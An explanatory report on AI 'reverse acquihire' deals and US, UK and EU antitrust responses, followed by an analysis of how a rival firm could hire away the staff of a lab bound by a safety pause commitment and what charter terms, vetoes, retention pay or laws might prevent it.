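The HSR Act only governs notice of deals. Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. When Congress passed it in 1914, it covered only purchases of shares. Companies got around it by buying assets instead, so Congress extended it to asset purchases in 1950.

The agencies can sue under section 7 even if the parties did not have to file, and even after the deal has closed. Mondaq cites the FTC's case against St. Luke's, an Idaho health system, as an example, and advises firms that decide not to report an acquihire to consider recording their reasons.

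But a suit under section 7 is much harder for the agencies than a complaint about a missing filing, because they must persuade a judge, market by market, that the deal threatens competition. The CMA could not find even a realistic prospect of harm in the Inflection deal, and Pi would have been a small rival in most markets. A US case about Character.AI might be stronger, because Google already had Gemini and Character.AI had a larger audience than Copilot in the CMA's UK figures.

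The agencies would also need a remedy. A judge can order a company to sell a factory it unlawfully bought, but cannot order engineers to return to their former employer. The closest precedent Fridman cites is a 2019 order that barred Disney from interfering when the buyer of certain businesses tried to hire the staff who ran them. A similar order could help a startup recruit its old team, if the team wanted to return and the startup could afford it. Adept and Inflection could hardly have matched what Amazon and Microsoft were paying.

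### The inquiries of 2024 and 2025

The Wall Street Journal reported on 6 June 2024 that the FTC was investigating whether Microsoft had structured its deal with Inflection to avoid review. According to Fridman, the agency had published no finding by May 2026.

Amazon's deal with Adept drew attention faster. On 11 July 2024, thirteen days after Adept's announcement, Senators Ron Wyden, Elizabeth Warren and Peter Welch wrote to both agencies about the deal. By 16 July the press was reporting that the FTC had opened an informal inquiry, a preliminary step that doesn't commit the agency to further action. The senators say their letter prompted the inquiry.

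At the end of August, while that inquiry was reportedly open, Amazon made a similar deal with Covariant, a startup that developed AI for robots. Amazon hired its founders and about a quarter of its employees, took a non-exclusive licence and paid the startup $380 million. Fridman notes that in January 2025 the Washington Post reported a whistleblower's claim that the deal had left Covariant a "zombie" startup. The senators later mentioned inquiries into the Inflection, Adept and Character.AI deals, but none into the Covariant deal.

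In the same month, FTC staff published a report on partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers. It came from a study under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency demand information from companies without accusing them of anything. The staff warned that such partnerships might lock in the dominance of large technology firms, according to the Office of Senator Warren, which quotes the report. It is the only official US document from this period that bears on the deals, and it does so indirectly, because it covers partnerships like the one between Microsoft and OpenAI, in which the developer keeps its staff and the cloud company buys influence.

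Bloomberg reported on 22 May 2025 that the Justice Department was examining whether Google had broken antitrust law through its deal with Character.AI, and whether the companies had structured the deal to avoid government scrutiny. In February 2026 the senators described the inquiry as still under way. The department has announced no result.

No public evidence shows that these inquiries slowed the hiring firms. Google made its deal with Windsurf in July 2025, seven weeks after the report about Character.AI. By then, regulators had reportedly opened inquiries into three of the earlier deals, and none had led to a penalty.

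### What officials said in 2026

Two members of the FTC publicly discussed reverse acquihires in January 2026. One of them, Commissioner Mark Meador, warned companies at a conference in California against "creative deal structures" and said that the FTC can examine hiring deals even when nobody has filed a merger notification. He also worried that firms might hire researchers to keep them from competitors, without putting them to good use, and called this "buy and kill, but for ultra-skilled labor".

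Meador's second concern does not fit the deals with Inflection, Adept, Character.AI and Windsurf very well, because the hiring firms put their recruits to work. Amazon's recruits released Nova Act within nine months, and Google's recruits from Windsurf released Antigravity within four. If the deals harmed competition, the harm more likely came from the loss of an independent startup, which a bulletin by the law firm Torys (2026) describes as the main problem regulators have identified.

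The next day the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Bloomberg Television that the agency was "beginning to examine" these deals to make sure they were not an attempt to get around merger review. According to CNA's *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports*, he blamed the previous administration's aggressive enforcement for making such deals common. Broughman and colleagues give a similar explanation.

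Ferguson said that the FTC could not write a single rule for when such a deal needs a filing, but that it might issue guidance "in the coming months". By late November, Mayer Brown was still reporting only his interview and no guidance. The FTC had reportedly been investigating Microsoft's deal since June 2024, but Ferguson's wording indicated that nineteen months later it was only beginning to examine this type of deal. The earlier inquiry evidently had not produced a settled position.

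It was uncertain from the start whether the FTC would act. The law firm Mintz noted in *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (February 2026) that the Trump administration generally favoured less regulation of AI, and that officials might bring formal cases, issue guidance or only review individual deals. The Justice Department's antitrust division changed leaders that month. Its acting head, Omeed Assefi, has called acquihires a "red flag", Torys reports.

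### Scale AI, Groq and the senators' letter

Senators Warren, Wyden and Richard Blumenthal wrote to both agencies on 4 February 2026, asking them to examine three newer deals closely and to block or reverse any that broke the law. The deals were Google's with Windsurf, Meta's with Scale AI and Nvidia's with Groq. The Meta and Nvidia deals differ enough from the four startups' deals to show how much this type of deal can vary.

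Scale AI prepares and labels data for training AI models. Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025 and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new AI lab, but took no licence. Because Meta bought shares, the agencies could challenge the deal under section 7 without a new theory of what counts as an asset. Their merger guidelines already warn that buying part of a company can harm competition. Before any authority reacted, Google, Scale's largest customer, cut ties with it, as did others who now saw it as part of a competitor. Within weeks Scale had dismissed 200 employees and stopped working with 500 contractors.

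Groq designs chips for running trained AI models, a market in which Nvidia, the leading maker of training chips, wanted to grow. In December 2025 Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's chip technology and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, its president, Sunny Madra, and other staff. Press reports give the price as either $17 billion or $20 billion because $17 billion went to Groq and another $3 billion to the employees who joined Nvidia, according to The National Law Review's *Nvidia-Groq’s “It’s Really Not a Merger” Business Deal Draws Delaware Fiduciary-Duty Suit*.

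The New York Times reported on 9 September 2026 that the Justice Department was investigating whether Nvidia had tried to avoid antitrust scrutiny in its licensing deal with Groq. Two unnamed sources told the paper that the department had opened the inquiry soon after the deal was announced and had sent Nvidia a formal demand for information. They said the department might fine Nvidia but would probably not require the companies to undo the deal, and that it might find no wrongdoing (The Indian Express, *US regulators are investigating Nvidia’s licensing deal with Groq*). The department declined to comment. An Nvidia spokesman said that the law promotes the right of inventors and workers to pursue their dreams.

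Groq still sells cloud computing, and in August 2026 it announced that it was raising $350 million, some of it from Nvidia. That will help Nvidia argue that it did not buy the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, adds that investigators will find it hard to prove their case, because such cases usually depend on who controls a company and Nvidia's licence gave it no control over Groq. But section 7 and the HSR Act also cover purchases of assets from a company that stays independent, so the main difficulty is showing that Nvidia acquired assets.

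A private lawsuit may reveal more than the official inquiry, because the plaintiffs could obtain documents explaining why Groq and Nvidia structured their deal as they did. On 2 October 2026 two former Groq engineers sued the company's directors and officers in Delaware, alleging that the board transferred the core technology and the engineering team to Nvidia without a shareholder vote or a search for other buyers. They ask the court to judge the deal by its economic substance, as the avoidance rule also requires. The claim concerns duties to shareholders, so a win would not settle any antitrust question.

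| Date | Event | Kind of record |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | FTC inquiry into Microsoft and Inflection | Press report; no findings published |
| July 2024 | FTC informal inquiry into Amazon and Adept | Press report |
| January 2025 | Whistleblower's claim about Amazon and Covariant | Press report |
| January 2025 | FTC staff report on AI partnerships | Official, but about a different kind of deal |
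| May 2025 | Justice Department inquiry into Google and Character.AI | Press report |
| January 2026 | Statements by Meador and Ferguson | Public statements by officials |
| February 2026 | Letter from three senators to both agencies | Public letter, with no legal force |
| September 2026 | Justice Department inquiry into Nvidia and Groq | Press report from two unnamed sources |

### Fridman's case that know-how is an asset

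Fridman, writing in the University of Chicago Law Review, argues that the agencies could require firms to notify them of reverse acquihires without a new statute. Her argument does not rely on the licence, since the parties could easily avoid a rule about licences by relabelling the money. Microsoft paid Inflection $620 million for a licence and $30 million for a promise not to sue. If a licence of that size had required a filing, Microsoft could have swapped the two amounts without changing the sum Inflection's investors received.

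She argues instead that the hiring firm acquires the startup's know-how and business information, and that these are assets under the HSR Act. In her view, the employees transfer the know-how but are not assets themselves.

Fridman's main evidence comes from merger settlements, in which the merging companies often agree to sell part of their business to a buyer who can replace the lost competition. The resulting orders list what the companies must hand over. Orders involving the brewer Anheuser-Busch InBev, the chemicals company Bayer and the cinema chain AMC all listed know-how. A 2019 order involving the food distributor US Foods defined business information to include "unwritten knowledge of employees, contractors, and representatives". She reasons that if the agencies can make a company sell its know-how, another company can buy it.

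Older legal authorities support the same conclusion. In 1990, FTC staff agreed that the HSR Act still applied to a purchase that the parties had restructured to include only intangible assets, among them trade secrets, know-how and customer lists. In a 1960 case under section 7, a federal court in New York wrote that "acquire" and "assets" are not technical terms and that the test is pragmatic. Fridman also cites the British, German and EU authorities, which all regarded Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a merger under their own laws.

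This shows that know-how can be an asset. It is weaker evidence that know-how alone is enough to require a filing. In the settlements, the companies handed over know-how to make a business work, together with the other things the buyer needed to compete. The 1990 deal included trademarks and customer lists, which Microsoft did not get from Inflection. After companies exploited the Clayton Act's failure to cover assets, Congress closed the gap in 1950. A judge who no longer has to defer to the FTC could decide that Congress should close this gap too.

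Fridman accepts that the agencies could not examine every engineer's change of job, and suggests three factors for deciding when a firm has acquired know-how:

- the price, counting all the money that goes to the startup, whatever the parties call it
- the number of staff who move, as a share of the workforce, along with their importance and whether those left behind can still compete
- whether the hiring firm carries on the startup's work, judged partly by whether it also gets the technology it needs to do so and whether the startup then closes or changes direction

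Inflection meets all three criteria. Microsoft paid $650 million, hired nearly everyone and continued the work on consumer AI, while Inflection turned to other customers. Adept comes close, but it kept building agents. Character.AI and Windsurf would also qualify on price, but most of their staff stayed. Fridman warns against requiring a fixed minimum share of staff to move, because a firm that pays billions for a few people must think them very valuable. Even so, Windsurf kept its product, its customers and enough engineers to interest another buyer within three days, so the case for a filing is weak on her own test of whether the remaining company can compete.

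Her measure of price counts only what the firm pays the startup, so a firm could lower the figure by paying less for the licence and more to the people it hires. Nvidia's $3 billion for Groq's employees, for example, would not count. Investors limit this because they want their money back before they give up their claims. Inflection's investors had put in about $1.5 billion, so Microsoft could not easily have avoided paying the startup.

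Fridman's position is also narrower than the CMA's on one point. The CMA said that a team with its know-how may be enough by itself for merger review, while Fridman thinks review might not be appropriate if a firm merely lured employees away and paid the startup nothing.

### Hiring as competition for workers

Critics of tighter enforcement reply that the hiring firms are competing for scarce workers by paying them more, which antitrust law normally encourages. At a discussion summarised in Cornerstone Research's *Acquihires and Labor Markets*, Dr Richter said that the startups might have been unable to compete without a deal, and that those that could compete were able to carry on because the licences were non-exclusive. She added that combining a licence with a release from non-compete agreements helps workers change jobs.

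That last benefit was small for these startups because California does not enforce such agreements against employees. The argument about non-exclusive licences is stronger for Windsurf than for Adept, which kept its technology but lost most of the people who could improve it.

Fridman argues that a firm competing for workers pays the workers, so these firms, which also paid the startups hundreds of millions of dollars or more, must have been acquiring something else. But a firm might pay the startup to avoid litigation, as Microsoft claimed, or to spare the founders' investors a loss, as Albergotti suggested of Adept, without wanting the startup's business. Even then, the firm gets a whole team that can continue its old work.

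She also compares the deals with predatory pricing. Low prices are normally good for customers, but a company breaks the law if it sells below cost to ruin its rivals and then raises prices. She argues that high pay can likewise be part of a plan to remove a competitor. The comparison applies only if the pay was meant to do this, and the agencies have published no evidence that it was.

A ProMarket contributor agrees that reverse acquihires often amount to mergers, but thinks both sides overlook a deeper problem, which is that antitrust law treats employment as an ordinary deal between a buyer and a supplier and presumes it is harmless. If the contributor is right, a filing rule for AI deals would leave that presumption in place.

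### Where to draw the line

A company that hires a few people from a supplier whose software it uses has taken on staff and a licence, as in a reverse acquihire. Unlike patents, know-how is not registered and has no legal boundaries, so a manager cannot look up whether the firm has just acquired some. American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector* recommends that the agencies judge each deal on its facts, and Ferguson also doubts that one rule could work.

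Case-by-case judgment suits section 7, where a court looks back at what a deal did, but it works poorly for the HSR Act, because the parties need to know before they close whether they must file, and they face daily penalties if they guess wrong. Fridman therefore suggests narrow rules, either a higher price threshold for deals in which know-how is the main asset or rules for the AI industry alone, like those the FTC made for drug patents.

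The FTC might have trouble defending a new rule. A federal court in Texas recently struck down its rule on HSR filings, Competition on the Merits reports. Guidance would be easier to issue and would tell companies how the FTC reads the HSR Act, but it would not bind the courts. The FTC could also get a ruling by bringing a case, most likely from the Groq inquiry if Nvidia does not settle as Canon and Toshiba did.

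### Whether existing law is enough

The most sceptical critics see no need for either. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, argues in *Acquihires and Antitrust* that the law's mostly lenient treatment of these deals "reflects design, not defect". It says the deals give founders a way out of a startup and let workers move, and that agencies should hold back when conduct is new and harm is uncertain. In *Acquihires and Other Antitrust Ghost Stories*, a March 2026 article on the blog Truth on the Market, it likens the present alarm to an earlier one about "killer acquisitions", in which a large firm buys a young rival to shut it down. The evidence for those came from the drug industry.

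Competition on the Merits also argues that new rules are unnecessary, but for a nearly opposite reason, which is that the agencies can already investigate and sue. The think tank doesn't expect current law to support most such cases. If the think tank is right, those powers are of little use against these deals. In either case, the firms can complete a deal before they have to defend it.

Fridman's central point is that the agencies should see a deal while they can still stop it. She does not claim that the deals harmed competition, and accepts that the agencies might have approved all of them. The lack of a case after more than two and a half years fits equally well with her view that authorities struggle to act once a team has moved and with her critics' view that there was little harm to pursue. The agencies have not published enough to show which is right.

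## Could a lab under a binding pause commitment be emptied in the same way?

No firm is known to have hired away the staff of a lab under an enforceable pause commitment. A hypothetical example based on the terms and prices of the four deals can show what might happen. A partial test also occurred in November 2023, when nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to move to Microsoft.

### An invented lab and its charter

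Suppose a lab with 3,000 employees trains some of the strongest AI models. Its charter forbids it to train a model with more than a stated amount of computing power until an outside evaluator confirms that its safeguards work. The clause is binding because stockholders can ask a court to enforce it. The lab reaches the limit, the evaluator finds the safeguards inadequate, and training stops. A larger firm with its own chips and models but no such clause wants the lab's researchers to build the next model, so it proposes the same five arrangements that Microsoft made with Inflection.

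As written, the clause would not affect any of the five, because it forbids training, and granting a licence or borrowing money is not training. To cover them, the founders would have had to add clauses about what the lab may do with its technology and its legal claims.

| Arrangement | Who has to agree | What a charter could do |
|---|---|---|
| Job offers | Each employee | Nothing |
| Licence | The lab | Forbid it, or allow it only if the training limit goes with it |
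| Waiver and release | The lab and its stockholders | Forbid the lab to give up its own claims |
| Line of credit | The lab | Forbid loans from a firm that is hiring its staff |
| Transition support | The lab | Forbid it, or allow it on conditions |

The larger firm could send job offers to all 3,000 employees on the same day. The lab's directors would have no vote on the offers, and California courts would not enforce non-compete agreements against the staff.

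A charter could do more about the licence. Without a licence, departing researchers would have to develop replacements for the lab's files and secret methods, and the time this takes depends on what the larger firm already has. Google was already training leading models when it licensed Character.AI's technology, and would have lost little time without it. Amazon would probably have lost more without Adept's, because its agent, Nova Act, drew on Adept's training methods.

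Microsoft made its job offers conditional on Inflection's waiver. If Inflection's charter had forbidden it to sign one, Microsoft could not have done the deal as planned. A firm more willing to go to court could hire the staff without a waiver, but it would risk lawsuits over trade secrets and over any managers who had recruited their colleagues before resigning.

The loan and the transition support mainly helped Inflection, so banning them would hurt the company left behind more than the hiring firm. A lab that had lost most of its staff would still have customers using its models, and its former employees might be the only people who could keep those models running safely. The lab's charter could let it accept their help on condition that they did not use what they saw to train the hiring firm's models.

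Directors might also ignore these clauses. Under the Delaware Code, a contract is not invalid merely because the company had no power to make it. A stockholder can ask a court to stop the contract, and the state's attorney general can sue. But much of the money in a reverse acquihire goes to stockholders, so they have little reason to object.

Stockholders can even remove the clause. A Delaware board can propose a charter amendment, which passes if holders of a majority of the voting stock approve it, unless the charter requires more votes. The larger firm could therefore offer to pay for a licence once the stockholders had removed the clause.

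### What it would cost

Microsoft paid Inflection about $650 million for the licence and the waiver, and hired about 70 people. That is roughly $9 million a person. At that rate, hiring 3,000 people would cost about $28 billion.

Google reportedly paid $2.4 billion in the Windsurf deal. Sacra's *Codeium split between Google and Cognition* gives an unconfirmed figure of roughly 40 staff who moved. That is $60 million a person, or $180 billion for a lab of 3,000 people. Dividing the same price by all 250 of Windsurf's employees gives $9.6 million a person and $29 billion for the lab, almost the same as for Inflection.

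In November 2023, Microsoft estimated that absorbing OpenAI's team would cost roughly $25 billion, according to court records that GeekWire examined. The sum was meant to match the employees' pay and unvested shares. OpenAI had about 770 employees, so the estimate works out to about $32 million each.

| Basis | Total | People | Per person | For 3,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, licence and waiver | $650 million | About 70 | $9.3 million | $28 billion |
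| Windsurf, staff who moved | $2.4 billion | About 40 | $60 million | $180 billion |
| Windsurf, all staff | $2.4 billion | 250 | $9.6 million | $29 billion |
| OpenAI, Microsoft's estimate | $25 billion | About 770 | $32 million | $97 billion |

Microsoft's revenue in its 2024 financial year was about $245 billion, according to the CMA. The lowest estimate is about a ninth of that, and the highest is almost three-quarters.

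The estimates differ so much partly because the payments covered different things. Microsoft's $650 million excluded what it paid Inflection's former staff. With their pay, the total was probably over $1 billion, which would raise the estimate for 3,000 people to at least $43 billion. Google's $2.4 billion reportedly included several years of pay, as The Decoder noted. The OpenAI estimate covered only pay and shares, with nothing for OpenAI's investors.

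Payments to investors also depend more on a company's value than on its number of employees. Fridman reasons that if firms use these deals only to avoid merger review, the licence fee should be close to the price of the whole company, less the expected cost of the review. Microsoft paid Inflection about a sixth of its last valuation, and Google paid up to four-fifths of what OpenAI had offered for Windsurf. The same fractions of a $300 billion lab would be about $49 billion and $240 billion.

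The pause would probably lower the price a larger firm had to pay. Investors would expect a lab that cannot train its next model to fall behind, and might accept much less than its last valuation, as Inflection's investors did. If the charter also ruled out a licence, the larger firm would have nothing to buy from the lab and could spend its money on the staff alone. Banning a licence could therefore make hiring the staff away cheaper, though legally riskier, and would leave the investors with nothing, so they would have a strong reason to want the ban removed.

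The larger firm would not need all 3,000 people either. Many would work in sales, support, law or administration, where it would already have staff. Google hired about 32 of Character.AI's 130 employees and, according to Entrepreneur, only a small senior group from Windsurf. If 100 people were enough, they would cost $6 billion at the Windsurf rate, or $8.4 billion at the $84 million per person Google paid in the Character.AI deal. The best-known researchers can cost more. Fridman cites a New York Times report of AI researchers negotiating pay packages of $250 million. At that price, 100 people would cost $25 billion.

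Whether 100 people would be enough depends on the firm. A firm that already trains models near the lab's limit mostly lacks knowledge of what works at the next scale. A small group could supply much of that knowledge and save the firm some failed training runs. A firm with chips but little experience would need many more people. Microsoft AI had about 10,000 employees in 2025 and still took seventeen months after the Inflection deal to release its first models.

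A large lab may also depend less on a few people than a startup does, because more of its staff know how its models are built. A group of 100 leaving a 3,000-person lab might therefore take a smaller share of its capability than Shazeer's group took from Character.AI.

### OpenAI's staff and Microsoft's offer

In November 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and its board could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. On 17 November, four of the six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive and director. They also removed the company's president, Greg Brockman, from the board, and he resigned from the company that day.

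Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board. By Saturday evening its lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., which could employ anyone who left OpenAI. On Sunday the board appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive of OpenAI. Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new research lab and would take any colleagues who wanted to join them.

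By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees (97%) had signed a letter demanding that the board resign and bring Altman back, and threatening to leave for Microsoft, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had voted to dismiss Altman but signed after pressure from staff. One person close to the negotiations told the newspaper that the other three directors were prepared to find out whether the employees would really leave.

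Other companies were recruiting at the same time. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) named Nadella and Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, as the most eager. Mustafa Suleyman also invited OpenAI's staff to join him at Inflection, four months before he left for Microsoft.

OpenAI announced Altman's return late on Tuesday 21 November. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the new board. Apart from Brockman and a handful of researchers who had resigned, the staff had stayed, and Microsoft did not have to spend the $25 billion.

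The threat also gave Microsoft a say in who joined the new board. Text messages reported by GeekWire show that Nadella and Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, rejected some of the names Altman sent them. Nadella later testified that he had opposed Diane Greene because of her ties to Google, and Bing Gordon because of his ties to Amazon. Microsoft suggested 13 or 14 candidates of its own, but OpenAI initially chose none of them, according to The American Bazaar. Microsoft therefore seems to have found it easier to block candidates than to get its own appointed. The CMA concluded that Microsoft's role in choosing the board was not decisive.

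Helen Toner, one of the directors who resigned, testified about the episode in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports her saying that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus" on how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. The offer had made the employees' threat to leave together much more credible. A director who cares about a mission can still decide that giving in serves it better than keeping control of an empty lab.

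Microsoft did not want OpenAI to fall apart. Nadella testified that he made the offer to keep employees from starting a new company or joining a competitor, and Courthouse News reports that the rivals he had in mind included Google and Musk's xAI. An investor with a large stake in a lab bound by a pause commitment could make the same offer for the same defensive reason, which would put similar pressure on the lab's directors.

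Microsoft's existing licence and its supply of computing power also made it unusually well placed to carry on OpenAI's work. Even if OpenAI's directors had refused to sign anything that weekend, they could have withheld very little from Microsoft. Similarly, a charter clause on licences would do little to restrict an investor that already held broad rights, so it would have to cover licences from the day the lab was founded.

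The comparison with the invented lab has limits. Nobody at OpenAI was trying to enforce a pause, and signing a letter is easier than changing jobs. The employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back, since much of their pay was tied to a company that seemed about to collapse.

The invented lab's board would be in a stronger legal position than OpenAI's in one respect. OpenAI's directors could reverse their decision, whereas new directors at the invented lab would still be bound by the training limit. The staff would have to demand a charter change from the board and the stockholders, who would lose a great deal of money if the staff left. The larger firm might then never have to hire anyone, because the lab could drop its commitment and resume training.

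### Reasons for doubt

The largest group known to have moved in the four deals was about 70 people, from Inflection. A lab of 3,000 is more than forty times that size. Microsoft was willing to take on OpenAI's 770 employees, but the plan never got beyond preparations, so it is not evidence that the new lab would have worked. A very large group would be harder to keep together, and rivals would approach its members during the move.

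Computing contracts could also hinder such a deal. A large lab reserves chips years ahead, and those contracts would stay with the lab when its staff left, so the larger firm would need spare capacity of its own for the next model. That would be a serious obstacle for many companies, but less so for a cloud provider that already supplied the lab. If the lab used fewer chips during the pause, the provider might be able to give the freed chips to the lab's former researchers. The lab might still have to pay for computing power it could not use, which would add to the pressure to end the pause.

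Some employees would have joined the lab because of its commitment and would refuse to leave, but OpenAI's experience suggests caution about relying on them. OpenAI's employees had joined an organisation with a public mission, and in their letter they accused the directors of undermining that mission. A specific training limit, known to every applicant, might attract people more committed to it than OpenAI's staff were to a broad mission. But if 90% of the hypothetical lab's employees refused, the larger firm could still hire the other 300.

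The larger firm would also be taking on work that an outside evaluator had just found inadequately safeguarded. Customers, politicians and its own employees might object. Microsoft publicly offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, and investors supported Altman's return, but nobody had officially found OpenAI's work unsafe. That offer is therefore poor evidence of how the public would react to a firm hiring a paused lab's staff.

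Merger authorities would have a stronger case than they had against Microsoft and Inflection, because a leading lab is a much more important competitor. The CMA already holds that acquiring a team with its know-how may be enough for a merger. But the authorities are slow, and they assess competition, not safety. Microsoft needed about a day to prepare its subsidiary, while the CMA took almost fifteen months, from 8 December 2023 to 5 March 2025, to reach a decision in its inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI.

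The deal might also matter less if the larger firm could already train models above the lab's limit. In that case, the lab's pause was not preventing the firm from building one, and hiring the staff would bring the model forward, perhaps by months. The loss would be greatest if the lab was well ahead of everyone else, because its pause would then have been the main thing delaying such a model.

### Attaching the limit to the technology

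The lab could write its training limit into any licence it grants. A narrow version would forbid the larger firm to use the lab's technology for models above the limit. A broad version would apply the limit to any model that the lab's former staff worked on, whoever owned the technology. The larger firm would have good reason to refuse the broad version, because accepting it would amount to joining the pause.

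If the four startups had been under pause commitments, the narrow version would probably have mattered most at Adept, because Amazon used its training methods. Microsoft AI went on to train its own new models, so a limit on Inflection's technology would have mattered less each year. Google could have done without Character.AI's licence. Google's Windsurf licence covered a coding tool, so a limit on training models would hardly have affected it.

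Someone would also have to enforce the licence's terms. Inflection depended on Microsoft for credit and technical help, and would have been reluctant to sue it. After July 2025, Windsurf's rights belonged to Cognition, which had no reason to enforce a safety promise made by the previous owners. The licence could instead give an independent organisation the right to sue.

A separate body, such as a foundation, could also hold the lab's newest model weights and let the lab use them only as the pause commitment allows. This would have changed little in the four deals, because the startups' models were soon out of date. Such a body could have stopped Microsoft from selling access to Inflection's existing model, but not from hiring the people who built it.

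The weights would be worth more at the hypothetical lab. Its last model would be among the strongest, and a firm that had the weights could continue training it instead of paying to start again. Withholding them would delay the firm for as long as the model stayed competitive. This would require strict security, because the lab's own engineers would have to work with the weights every day.

### A veto for someone outside the lab

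The lab's charter could require an outside body to approve any licence, any waiver and any change to the charter. Investors already negotiate similar rights for commercial reasons. According to GeekWire, Microsoft's 2019 investment gave it an effective veto over "Major Decisions" at OpenAI, including changes to the company's structure, because it had contributed 85% of the relevant capital. Public officials can hold such a power too, as when the attorneys general of California and Delaware approved OpenAI's restructuring in 2025.

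At Inflection, an outsider with a veto over the waiver could have stopped the deal as Microsoft had planned it, or demanded conditions for consenting. An outsider with a veto could have done the same at Adept, Character.AI and Windsurf, where the startup also had to grant a licence. The veto holder would not have been about to join the hiring firm or receive its money.

The Windsurf case also shows how a firm can get around a veto. Microsoft's rights over OpenAI's technology reportedly helped to prevent OpenAI from buying Windsurf, and Google then hired the startup's leaders. A firm that cannot get the outside body's consent could recruit the lab's staff without licensing its technology. The veto would still delay the firm and expose it to lawsuits.

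The body would also need to withstand the pressure that OpenAI's directors faced. They ran the organisation whose staff were about to leave, so refusing meant letting it collapse. An outside body with no responsibility for the lab's survival could hold out more easily. Critics would say that it would also have less reason to avoid mistakes, since it would not suffer the consequences.

### Pay that depends on staying

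Startup employees usually earn their shares over several years and lose the unearned part if they resign. This discourages people from leaving, but a hiring firm can replace what they lose, as Microsoft planned to do for OpenAI's staff. The lab could go further and cancel shares that employees have already earned if those employees join another firm to continue the paused work. California courts would probably refuse to enforce that, for the same reason they do not enforce non-compete agreements.

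A reward for staying has a better chance of holding up. The lab could set money aside to pay everyone still there when the pause ended. If 100 leading researchers were each due $20 million, a competitor would have to add $2 billion to its offer. That is a lot for the lab to set aside, but it would only raise the lowest estimate for those 100 people from $6 billion to $8 billion.

Setting aside money for employees who stayed would have made little difference at Adept, whose ordinary shares were probably almost worthless by the time of the deal. It might have raised the price of hiring Inflection's staff. Google could evidently pay Shazeer and Mohan more than their startups could have promised them. At Windsurf, the money would at least have protected the employees Google did not hire, who were not paid for their shares until Cognition bought the company.

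### Laws that cover every large developer

A firm could hire a bound lab's staff to continue the paused work only if its own rules were looser than the lab's. A law that set the same limit for every developer would remove that difference. Current laws apply to developers regardless of where their staff came from, but none of the main ones sets a general limit on training.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. If a developer writes a pause condition into its framework, the law gives that condition some force, but the developer can change the framework if it publishes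 the new version and explains the change. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these providers and require them to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. This authority is closer to a power to stop a release, though it depends on the Commission's judgment of a particular model.

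None of these duties was in force when the four deals took place. The EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply three weeks after Google announced the Windsurf deal. Even if all the laws had been in force, most of the startups would have been too small for California's main duties. Microsoft, Amazon and Google would have been covered, so the staff would have moved to more heavily regulated companies.

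A law that imposed the invented lab's limit on every large developer would have bound all three hiring firms. They could still have hired the lab's staff, but not to train the model it had paused. If the law set a looser limit than the lab's charter, a firm that hired the staff could still have them do work that the charter barred but the law allowed. A team that moved to a developer in another country might also be beyond the law's reach, particularly if that developer did not offer its models where the law applied.
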